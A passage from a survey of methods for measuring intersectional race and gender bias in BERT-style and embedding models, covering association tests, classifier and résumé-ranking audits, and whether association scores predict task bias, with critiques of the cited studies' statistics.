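*Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) combines many identities in one description and measures how they change the model's representation of the word "person". Each phrase starts with words such as "a young thin", goes on to height, intelligence, class, race, religion and other attributes, and ends with "female person" or "male person". Two options for each of 12 attributes give 4,096 phrases.

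They took the top-layer vector of "person" from each phrase and scored its pleasantness. They trained a classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones, then scored each vector by its position along the direction that best divided the two sets, rather than by cosine similarity. They then compared the 2,048 phrases containing "white" with the 2,048 otherwise identical phrases containing "black", and did the same for the other attributes.

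| Model | White over Black | Male over female | Cisgender over transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| GPT-Neo | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| T5 | 0.31 | −0.93 | 0.09 |
| XLNet | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did not test BERT, but the first two models are close relatives of it. A positive *d* means that "person" was more pleasant with the first term. The effects of race and sex are small in most models, and their direction varies. The researchers suggest that "person" is more pleasant with "black" in GPT-Neo because English writers rarely describe a person as White, but they did not test this explanation.

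Their phrases provide the intersectional context named in their title, but their comparisons average over it. The effect of "black" is an average over male and female phrases, so the published results contain no interaction between race and sex. They write that the biases they found are likely to intensify one another, but these averages cannot support that claim. The data could test it, because each combination of race and sex occurs in 1,024 phrases, and regrouping the existing scores would give the four means needed for the interaction formula. Even then, the result would depend on the single words "black" and "white", in phrases no one would write.

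Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues compared the models' pleasantness scores with human ratings of 399 words and found that the learned direction matched the ratings better than cosine similarity did. In GPT-Neo's top layer, the correlation was 0.81 with the learned direction and 0.56 with cosine similarity. In RoBERTa's top layer, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.33. These results support the suspicion that distorted geometry affects FISE's BERT counts, because two of FISE's three extraction methods apply cosine similarity to the top layer. Black women's share was highest with the third method, which used the first four layers.

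### The log-probability bias score

BERT learned by filling in blanks, so a researcher can ask it to do the same in a bias test. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, turned this into a score. To measure how strongly BERT associates men with programming:

1. Give BERT "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
2. Hide the occupation too, giving "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" in the first blank. This is the prior, which reflects how much BERT favours "he" in such a sentence anyway.
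3. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat the steps with "she" and subtract that score from the score for "he".

$$\text{association} = \log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

If "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers that of "she" from 0.10 to 0.05, the two associations are 0.41 and −0.69, and the bias score is their difference, 1.10. Without the correction, BERT would seem to link men to almost every occupation simply because "he" is a common word.

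Kurita and colleagues compared the log-probability score with an ordinary WEAT on BERT's vectors. On five standard tests, the score always gave significant results and WEAT never did. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a later toolkit that includes the score, also describes it as having detected bias that WEAT missed.

The comparison is less one-sided for race. WEAT's effect size for race and pleasantness was 1.00, larger than the 0.89 from the log-probability score. The WEAT result was not significant, partly because BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African American names. With five names a side, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. The log-probability test used the words "black" and "white" instead of names and calculated its p-value by shuffling the much longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which gave it more statistical power.

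Correcting for the prior does not remove every offset either. When Kurita and colleagues scored several hundred adjectives, 80.0 per cent of the positive ones and 78.9 per cent of the negative ones leaned towards "he". Counting only the positive traits would make BERT look biased in favour of men, and counting only the negative ones would make it look biased against them.

### Comparing fill-in scores with human judgements

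None of Kurita and colleagues' tests combines race and gender. In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) checked fill-in tests against people's answers, then extended the tests to paired groups. They asked Americans how society views 25 groups on 16 scales, such as powerless to powerful, and kept the answers of 133 participants who passed attention checks. They compared these answers with the models' scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

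| Measure | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| CEAT, adapted to single groups | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| Log-probability score | 0.094 | 0.169 |
| Log-probability score, counting every word piece | 0.015 | 0.175 |
| Sensitivity test | 0.116 | 0.199 |

Cao and colleagues' own measure, the sensitivity test, calculates how much the model's last layer would have to change for the trait to become its top prediction. Fill-in measures matched people's views much better than CEAT in RoBERTa but not in BERT, where all the correlations were weak. The comparison slightly favours the fill-in measures because Cao and colleagues chose their templates to match some of the same human answers.

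The sensitivity test was used on RoBERTa to look for emergent traits of paired groups, meaning traits that scored higher for the pair than for either group alone. Judged against Ghavami and Peplau's student lists, 83 per cent of the race and gender traits the test picked out were correct, compared with 72 per cent for random guessing. The test found 65 per cent of the correct traits, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. RoBERTa may therefore encode some of the students' stereotypes, though the test did only modestly better than guessing.

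The rule does not isolate an interaction, because the separate effects of race and gender can add up to a score for the pair that is higher than both groups' scores. Some results also look like side effects of the wording. "Dominant" was among the 50 strongest emergent traits for Black, Indian and Native American women and for Latinas, so it is unlikely to be a stereotype of Black women in particular. The list also included the opposite trait, "dominated", for Indian women.

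### The Fill-Mask Association Test

Bao (2024) developed the Fill-Mask Association Test, which compares the probability of the same word in two opposite sentences, and tried it in 15 validation studies. Bao and Gries (2024), in *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, used it to test for an interaction between race and gender directly. They gave 12 models from the BERT family sentences such as "___ women are masculine" and "___ women are feminine" and recorded the probabilities of "Asian" and "Black" in the blank. For each racial word *w*, the score is

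$$\mathrm{LPR}(w) = \log\frac{p(w \mid \text{masculine})}{p(w \mid \text{feminine})}$$

A positive score means BERT assigns the word a higher probability in the masculine sentence. Both probabilities are for the same word, so its overall frequency largely cancels out and no separate prior is needed.

The design covers six traits, each with 12 pairs of opposite phrases. Each pair was used in three sentence forms, which start with the blank, "The" or "Most", and each form had versions about men, women and people in general. With two racial words and 12 models, this gives 2 × 6 × 12 × 3 × 3 × 12 = 15,552 scores. Bao and Gries divided all the scores by the same standard deviation and analysed them in a single regression.

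The table shows the gap between Asian and Black people for each gender. A positive figure means the models rate the Asian group higher. The last column is the gap among men minus the gap among women.

| Trait | Gap among men | Gap among women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | −0.46 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Physically strong | −0.22 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Sociable | 0.40 | 0.37 | +0.03 |
| Moral | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
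| Capable | 0.27 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Assertive | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 |

The models associate Asian men less strongly with masculinity than they do Black men, but they show no such difference between Asian and Black women. For most other traits, the models apply similar racial stereotypes to both genders. They portray Black women and men as stronger, more assertive, less sociable and less capable than Asian people of the same gender.

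### Why this is a direct test of interaction

The last column is the interaction formula with Asian people in place of White people. It subtracts one racial gap from another, which is valid because all the gaps share a unit, unlike effect sizes from separate WEATs. The sentences also name the combined group, so the score for "Black women" comes from predictions about Black women rather than from separate race and gender axes.

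The regression includes a term for whether the racial gap on each trait depends on gender. This effect was statistically significant but small. Its partial eta squared, the variance an effect explains as a share of that variance plus the unexplained variance, was 0.002. The figure for variation in the racial gap across traits was 0.026, about 13 times as large.

An average over six traits obscures which of them show the interaction. The published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.17 for each difference in the table. The result for masculinity is therefore clear, the one for morality is just outside the margin, and the other four are compatible with zero. The evidence supports a compound stereotype about masculinity, and perhaps one about morality, in models where race otherwise has much the same effect for men and women.

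Bao and Gries also compare men with women of the same race and report that the models associate masculinity less strongly with Asian men than with Asian women. The score cannot support this conclusion because the sentence already contains "men" or "women", so the probability of "Asian" measures how Asian men compare with men in general and how Asian women compare with women in general.

Suppose a model labels 80 per cent of men and 70 per cent of Asian men masculine, but only 20 per cent of women and 25 per cent of Asian women. The score would be −0.54 for Asian men and +0.29 for Asian women, even though the model labels far more of the men masculine. Comparing racial groups within one gender avoids this problem, because both groups have the same reference point. The interaction also avoids it, because it is the difference between two such comparisons.

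### Limits of the test

Bao and Gries did not include White people. Their result for masculinity could mean that the models treat Asian men as unusually feminine, Black men as unusually masculine, or both, and the study cannot distinguish these possibilities without a fifth group for comparison. It also does not test whether Black women differ from White women or White men, the contrasts most other studies of BERT use. Adding "White" to the possible answers would be easy, but the word's other meanings and writers' tendency not to mention White people's race would complicate the comparison.

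The blank holds only one item from the model's vocabulary, so "African American" does not fit, and neither do most Black women's first names, which BERT splits into pieces. Cao and colleagues tried combining the probabilities of the pieces, but this lowered BERT's agreement with people from 0.094 to 0.015. A fill-in test can therefore use group labels, but it is hard to check whether names give the same result.

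Templates also remain a weakness. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) notes that the other words in a template affect the probability of the word being tested. Bao and Gries found no significant difference between their three sentence forms in how the racial gap varied by trait, but the forms differ by only one word at the start. Some of their phrases, such as "women are womanly" and "men are like men", would be rare in ordinary writing. A wider range of sentences would be a harder test.

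Fill-in scores also measure word predictions, which BERT calculates from its token vectors with an additional output layer. A search engine that compares sentence vectors does not use that layer, and a stereotype in the predictions may be weaker or stronger in the vectors.

### What agreement between models means

Bao and Gries report an agreement of 0.90 between the 12 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They calculated it from the log probabilities of the filled-in words, not from the bias scores. These probabilities can agree across models because some sentences are more natural than others, or because "Black" is a likelier word than "Asian" in certain positions. The log ratio is designed to remove much of this effect, so the 0.90 figure does not measure how well the models agree about stereotypes.

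The figure also describes the reliability of an average over 12 models. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so 12 models that agree only moderately can produce a very reliable average. The standard conversion gives the agreement to expect from single models:

$$\frac{0.90}{12 - 11 \times 0.90} = 0.43$$

The probabilities could differ noticeably depending on which of these models a researcher tests, which is a good reason to use several, as Bao and Gries did.

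The models are also not independent of one another, because eight of the 12 were trained on the same combination of Wikipedia and books, and several are smaller versions trained to imitate a larger model. Agreement among them makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one model, but they could all share a bias in the training text or a reaction to an odd template. Separate results for the masculinity interaction in each model would be the most useful addition, because they would show whether the gap between −0.46 and 0.00 is common to all 12 or comes from a few.

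## Measuring compound bias directly in tasks

Researchers can also test a finished system, such as a résumé search or a comment filter, and count how often it makes mistakes about members of each group or fails to select them. Differences between groups in these rates are task bias. Whether association scores predict task bias is a separate question, but measuring either one raises the same problem of comparing groups defined by both race and gender.

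### Error rates, selection rates and rankings

The usual measure for a classifier is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in a category whom the system correctly assigns to it. If a recruitment tool recognises 90 per cent of White male engineers but only 70 per cent of Black female engineers, the TPR gap is 20 percentage points. The false positive rate matters more when false positives cause the harm, as when a filter deletes harmless comments.

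Selection rates leave aside whether a decision was right. Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, use the disparate impact ratio, which some regulations require to be above 0.8:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{\Pr(\text{selected}\mid\text{disadvantaged group})}{\Pr(\text{selected}\mid\text{privileged group})}$$

Their adjusted version divides this ratio of selection rates by the same ratio in the labels. Suppose a system selects 20 per cent of Black women and 40 per cent of White men, a ratio of 0.5. If 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men are labelled as qualified, the ratio in the labels is 0.6 and the adjusted figure is 0.83. The adjustment only makes sense if the labels are fair, because it discounts any bias that the system shares with them.

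In a ranking, one can compare each group's share of the top 10 per cent with its share of the whole pool. With four groups of equal size, each should hold about a quarter of the top places.

The data can be real documents with known authors, or copies of one document that differ only in the name. Real documents include everything that varies between groups, such as schools, hobbies and word choice, so a gap between groups may have many causes. Name-swapped copies isolate the effect of the name but leave out those other differences.

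### A gap that single-axis checks miss

Suppose a system has these true positive rates, and each group contains 100 qualified people:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Black | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The system recognises 70 of 100 White women and 70 of 100 Black men, but 90 of 100 people in each of the other two groups. It therefore recognises 160 of 200 people of each race and each gender, and would pass an audit by race or by gender, although the interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.9 = 0.4. If the 0.9s and 0.7s were swapped, the averages would stay the same, but Black women and White men would be recognised less often than the other groups.

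Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. Lalor and colleagues use a worst-case measure that detects it, the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate:

$$\mathrm{FV} = \max_g \left|\mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{all}}\right|$$

The gap is 0 for the single-axis groups in the example and 0.1 for the combined ones. The differences cancel exactly only when the groups are the same size. With 150 qualified Black men and 50 qualified Black women, the rate for Black people would be 0.75, and an audit by race would show a small gap that appeared to be due to race alone. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) cites work by Subramanian and colleagues showing that debiasing methods that treat race and gender as independent groups are prone to the same problem.

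### Why small groups give noisy estimates

Splitting people into more groups leaves fewer in each. The 95 per cent margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* people is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 0.8 measured on 1,000 people, the margin is ±0.025, so the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.82. With 50 people, the margin is ±0.11 and the interval is 0.69 to 0.91. A sample of 50 is therefore too small to reliably distinguish a group with a true rate of 0.8 from either group in the example.

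The interaction between race and gender combines the sampling errors of four group rates, so its margin of error is about ±0.22 with 50 people per group and ±0.05 with 1,000. For a true positive rate, only people who belong in the category count towards the group size. A test set of 1,000 people that is 5 per cent Black women includes 50 Black women, of whom perhaps 10 are engineers.

A researcher can make thousands of résumés for Black women by swapping names, but this does not solve the problem because, as in template tests, more copies cannot make up for a shortage of names.

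### Occupations from online biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test data for this kind of work, 397,340 English biographies collected from the web. A classifier predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from their biography, minus the first sentence, which states the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

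The study's simplest classifier, based only on which words occur, recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier identified correctly. A recruiter who relied on it would see a field even more male than the real one. Across occupations, the classifier tended to recognise members of the more common gender at a higher rate.

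De-Arteaga and colleagues also removed first names and swapped the pronouns, which changed the predictions for 5.5 per cent of biographies with this classifier and 12.2 per cent with one that averages static word vectors. Deleting names and pronouns before training narrowed the gaps but didn't close them, because other words still indicated gender. A separate classifier predicted gender from the remaining text with up to 68.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

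None of this work involved race or BERT. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) added race by estimating from first and last names how likely each person was to be White. Before any debiasing, the largest gap for a single occupation was 0.51 by gender and 0.12 between White and non-White people. The comparison may understate the racial gap, because names are an imprecise indicator of race. If 80 per cent of the people in each labelled group belonged there, a true gap of 0.10 would typically appear as 0.06.

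Romanov and colleagues give intersections as a reason for their debiasing method, and some of their name clusters separate White men from White women. But they report the race and gender gaps separately, so their system could have the pattern in the worked example without anyone noticing.

Later studies tested newer encoders but did not examine combinations of race and gender. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) trained BERT and its relative ALBERT on the biographies and compared the gaps between real men and women with the gaps that appeared when gender was swapped. For a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps were in opposite directions, so an audit that uses only one method can misidentify which gender is at a disadvantage. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine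 embedding models on biographies and found that all nine encoded substantial gender information. It lists ethnicity as future work.

### Abusive-language labels

A classifier can also inherit bias from the people who labelled its training data. For *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) started with 99,996 tweets and kept 91,951 after removing duplicates. Crowd workers had given each tweet a label such as abusive, hateful or normal. The data did not include the users' race or gender, so Kim and colleagues used software to estimate whether each tweet's language was more typical of African American or White English, and of men or women.

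Tweets in African American English were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labelled "abusive", with little difference by gender. The "hateful" label depended on the combination of race and gender. Tweets in the African American male group were up to 77 per cent more likely to have that label, while those in the African American female group were only slightly more likely to have it than tweets in the White groups.

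Unlike most work on encoders, this study estimated the interaction directly, as a term in a logistic regression, so the estimate is on a multiplicative scale. The estimate is fragile because the gender classifiers were right only about 70 per cent of the time. Random errors would shrink the gaps, but these errors may not be random, because the software classified gender from the same words that the crowd workers judged. If swearing makes the software more likely to label a tweet male, the tweets labelled male will contain more swearing, whoever wrote them. Kim and colleagues themselves advise against taking the result at face value.

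*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) extends this work from labels to trained models. It finds the same bias against tweets in African American English, masculine tweets and tweets that are both, and gives evidence that BERT-based models pass it on. Balancing the training data made the models fairer by gender but not by race.

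### Ten tasks with BERT and RoBERTa

Lalor and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and a model with static embeddings on ten tasks, including detecting hate speech and estimating from people's writing how anxious they are or how well they handle numbers. They compared groups that differed in both race and gender, non-White women and White men, then added age, income and education where the data allowed.

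The disparities usually grew with each added trait. On the numeracy task, BERT's adjusted ratio was 1.21 for gender alone, 2.46 with three traits and 3.23 with five. A ratio above 1 can still harm the disadvantaged group, because a clinic that wrongly believes a patient is comfortable with numbers may not explain a dose properly. On some other tasks the disparities barely changed, and the ratio for trust in doctors rose only from 1.03 to 1.09.

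The growth in bias that Lalor and colleagues describe as amplification doesn't require an interaction between traits. Five traits that each raised the ratio by 26 per cent would together give a ratio of about 3.2, even if none affected the others. Their design cannot distinguish an interaction from separate effects because it leaves out White women and non-White men. They also average over several combinations of traits, so no published figure isolates race and gender.

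Noise explains part of the growth in the worst-case measure, which often increased by a factor of three to ten. If five binary traits are evenly split and independent, moving from one trait to all five shrinks each group from 1/2 of the sample to 1/32. Chance errors would then be four times as large, even in a perfectly fair system.

The hate-speech results are harder to dismiss because the task has 83,078 tweets. BERT's worst-case gap rose from 0.04 for gender to 0.11 with two traits and 0.17 with three. Its adjusted ratio stayed between 0.97 and 0.99, so BERT would have passed a check of that ratio alone. But the adjusted ratio accounts for differences in the labels, and Lalor and colleagues report that with three traits BERT was significantly less likely to flag the disadvantaged group's tweets. Debiasing BERT for gender barely changed either measure.

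### Ranking résumés with embedding models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the most direct test of combined race and gender groups in search. Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models based on Mistral-7B, a text generator much larger than BERT. Like a BERT-style encoder, each model turns a document into one vector.

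1. Take 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.
2. Put a name at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of the four groups and always the surname Williams.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each résumé and each job description, averaged over ten wordings of the search instruction.
4. Select the top 10 per cent for each job and test whether the groups being compared have equal shares.

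Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests per comparison. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tests.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Men's and women's names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
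| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper gives 8.6 per cent for Black names in the first row, which is not a whole number of tests. Its discussion mentions two occupations in one model, hence the 2.)

Men's names do better than women's when both races are pooled, but women's names do slightly better among White names and much better among Black names. The results can differ in this way because each test takes its top 10 per cent from a different pool, but anyone who read only the second row would conclude that women are at a disadvantage.

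Black men fared worst in these comparisons, although Black women would have come last if the disadvantages of race and gender simply added up. The race gap appears mainly among men, so the interaction is probably positive, meaning that Black women do better than the separate effects predict. Its size is unknown because the table shows how many tests were significant, not how large the gaps were. The pattern fits the psychologists' idea that people picture a typical Black person as a man, which could tie racial stereotypes more strongly to Black men. Black women were still at a disadvantage in GritLM, one of the three models, where White women's names beat theirs in all nine occupations. In the other two models, Black women's names were ahead in seven tests and White women's in four.

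Wilson and Caliskan only compared groups that share a race or a gender, so they did not test Black men against White women, or Black women against White men, the contrast used in most association tests. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), an article for the Brookings Institution, they again stress the harm to Black men and point out that few laws require audits of such systems.

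### Whether the result depends on the names

Wilson and Caliskan chose White names about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, to mirror the American population. When they replaced these with White names as common as the Black men's, the overall race result reversed, with Black names ahead in 14 tests and White names in 6. They reported this check only for race as a whole, so nobody knows whether White men would still be ahead of Black men in every test.

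The finding that Black women did better than Black men is more reliable. Wilson and Caliskan intended the two sets of names to be equally common, but their lists give a median of about 1.8 million occurrences in a large text collection for Black men's names and 0.5 million for Black women's. The reversal suggests that common names have an advantage, so frequency should have helped Black men. The lists are also flawed because Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad may suggest a religion as much as a race, and Asha, Nisha and Chandra, on the Black women's list, are common Indian names.

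As with BERT, rare names can put Black applicants at a disadvantage even without a stereotype. Removing names before the search would prevent this, but would leave other clues to race in the résumé.

### Commercial models and ordinary instability

A year later, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They used 154 job posts and 100 names for each of the four groups, five times as many names as Wilson and Caliskan used. Two of the authors work at Cohere.

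The favoured group depended on the model. In the top 10 per cent from Cohere's model, White women were the largest group 48 per cent of the time and Black men 4 per cent. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group 73 per cent of the time and White women 5 per cent. If names made no difference, each group would be the largest about a quarter of the time. Black men's low rate with Cohere's model agrees with the earlier study.

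Seshadri and colleagues also show why the percentage of tests that are significant is a poor measure of the size of a bias. When they tested each job post separately, an average of 3.7 per cent of tests showed unequal shares. Pooling the posts for each occupation raised this to 30.7 per cent, mostly because larger samples make small differences significant. White men's 27 wins out of 27 over Black men therefore show that the bias is consistent in direction, but the gap may still be small.

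They also measured what share of the top five résumés drop out of the top five when the name changes. Changing the name's race or gender removed 46 per cent on average, but swapping in another name from the same group removed about as many, so the 46 per cent is not in itself evidence of severe discrimination. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73 per cent. Because these rankings are unstable under almost any change, an audit needs same-group swaps as a baseline.

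The direction of the name change is more informative than the total number of résumés that dropped out. In Mistral's model, 63 per cent of top-five résumés fell out of the top five when a man's name was changed to a woman's, compared with 28 per cent when a woman's name was changed to a man's. Random instability would affect both about equally.

### Audits in 2026

Most new audits of embedding models examine one trait at a time. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) ranks résumés with a compact sentence-embedding model and varies gender, age, place of residence, language and disability, but not race. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tests gendered wording in five languages. In English, its measure of the bias's direction sometimes took extreme values, but résumés moved by less than one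 place. This is another case of a consistent bias that was too small to matter much. The evidence on combined race and gender bias in embedding models still comes mainly from the two résumé studies of 2024 and 2025.

More studies have tested chatbots, but these are a different kind of model, and their developers train them further on how to behave. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen chatbots on résumés and found that only the old GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male names. Most of the others leaned towards Black and female candidates, possibly because of that extra training. An embedding model trained only to match résumés with jobs may not have been corrected in this way, so a company can't assume that its search engine is fair because a chatbot is. The study also reports the race and gender gaps separately, which could hide a penalty for Black men.

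*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one of the chatbot studies, compares each group's résumés with a copy that has no name. Some models scored every named candidate lower than the nameless copy, and others scored them all higher. Embedding audits could easily use the same control to test whether White men's names raise a résumé's similarity to the job or Black men's names lower it.

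## Whether association scores predict bias in tasks

An association test needs only word lists and a model, while a test of a finished system needs realistic data for every group. Association scores would therefore save work if they predicted how fairly a search engine or comment filter would treat Black women. Researchers have been looking for such a link since 2020, mostly for gender alone. They usually conclude that it is weak or unreliable, although some of their own results are less negative.

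### How researchers test for a link

Papers on this question call association scores "intrinsic" and task bias "extrinsic". The usual test has four steps:

1. Collect several models, or make many altered versions of one model.
2. Give each one an association score.
3. Build the same system on each, such as a hate-speech filter, and measure the gap between groups.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation *r* between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

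A correlation across models measures whether those with stronger associations also have larger gaps in task results. It doesn't measure whether the models are biased, so it could be zero even if every encoder placed Black women's names near unpleasant words and every résumé search ranked Black women last.

Measuring a correlation well also takes many models. With 12 models and no true relationship, *r* will fall between about −0.57 and 0.57 in 95% of studies. With 19 models, the range is still about −0.45 to 0.45.

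### Static embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared WEAT scores with task bias across hundreds of trained models. They used word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences. They varied the bias in the vectors to get a wide range of scores, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

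One task in the study was English coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. The study covered gender bias and bias against migrants, but not racial bias.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues plotted 32 combinations of association test, embedding, task and error measure, and found no trend that held across them. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with task bias for word2vec but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets the system catches) tended to rise as WEAT rose when they adjusted the vectors after training, but to fall as WEAT rose when they edited the training text.

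Coreference may have given the best result because its test sentences and the WEAT lists both use common career words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) followed up by taking the WEAT words from the tasks' own test data. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even when WEAT was zero, coreference F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, so a developer who stopped debiasing at that point would still have a biased system.

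*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also shows that the correlation depends on the data. Orgad and colleagues had found strong correlations between an internal measure of gender bias and several measures of task bias, using the same dataset for both. When *Choose Your Lenses* calculated the internal measure on a different set of sentences, *r*² fell to 0.025, so the measure explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in task bias. SEAT may also predict task bias poorly, because its test sentences, such as "This is Lakisha", have little in common with a résumé or an online comment.

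### Contextual models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured associations with CEAT and a version of Kurita and colleagues' log-probability score. For task bias, they measured how often two comment filters wrongly flagged comments that mention a group, and how toxic or negative the models' own text was after prompts about that group. They tested gender, race and religion separately.

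| Task measure | Gender, CEAT | Gender, log-probability | Race, CEAT | Race, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, Jigsaw comments | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 |
| False positives, HateXplain posts | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The two large correlations, 0.73 and 0.67, are both for race and both statistically significant. But the log-probability score that predicted racial bias on HateXplain had a correlation of −0.37 on Jigsaw, even though the two filters do similar jobs. The figures for generated text cover only 12 models.

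Matching the association test to the task often strengthened the correlation between association scores and bias in the task. The original CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, which Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues replaced with words typical of toxic and harmless comments. The correlation for race on HateXplain rose from −0.05 to 0.49, and the one for gender and toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation for race and sentiment fell from 0.67 to −0.18, perhaps because the toxic words did not suit a sentiment task.

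However, they summarised each model by the variance of its scores across groups, which shows how far apart the groups are but not which one is worse off. A model whose vectors favour White people and whose filter favours Black people by a similar margin would therefore count as evidence that association scores predict task bias.

### Thirteen models and one overlooked correlation

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) compared three association scores for gender and occupations with a different kind of task bias. The study measured how well each model's guesses for a missing word matched men's and women's guesses. A model is biased against women on this test if it predicts men's choices better than women's.

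They conclude that the two kinds of measure are uncorrelated but report only the sign of each correlation. Their tables list the scores for all 13 models, which is enough to calculate the size of each correlation.

| Association score | Gap in first guesses | Gap in ranking of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability score | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| WEAT, word alone, first four layers | 0.19 | 0.61 |
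| WEAT, word in a template, token vector | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Five of the six values are small, but 0.61 is statistically significant on its own, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. It could be a fluke, since one of six tests will often look significant. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship but don't establish that there is none. The association scores also differ on which models are biased, so they cannot all predict the same gap.

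The word-guessing data came from people grouped by combinations of gender, race, age and education. Cabello and colleagues averaged over race, age and education because their association scores covered only gender. If their association test had covered combinations of race and gender, they could have compared Black women with the other three race-gender groups.

Cabello and colleagues cite work by Kaneko and colleagues that also found weak correlations between bias scores and task behaviour in contextual models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of the field that a model's bias score can change while its behaviour in a task does not. None of the correlation studies described here measures race and gender jointly in both the bias scores and the tasks.

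### Text about a group and text by its members

Cabello and colleagues argue that we should expect no link, because an association test measures how a model represents words about a group, while many fairness tests measure how well it works for the group's members. Their example is an imaginary country of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Each group uses the name of one other group as an insult, as southerners do with "northern" when they complain, and never uses its own.

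Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to associate "northern" with negative sentiment, and a developer removes this association to be fair to northerners. The model's accuracy on northerners' writing stays the same because they never use the word. It gets worse at classifying southerners' complaints, so the debiasing harms southerners without helping northerners.

Debiasing a group's words helps its members only if they use those words more often than other people do, or in different ways. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and give counterexamples. On Twitter, Democrats mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do, and young children write about college more than college-age adults do.

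However, the assumption is reasonable for many uses of sentence encoders. A résumé normally has the applicant's name at the top, and a biography uses its subject's pronouns. If an encoder places the name Lakisha closer to unpleasant words, the effect falls on applicants called Lakisha. The thought experiment applies better to comment filters, where people write about one another, than to résumé searches.

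### Reducing bias before training for a task

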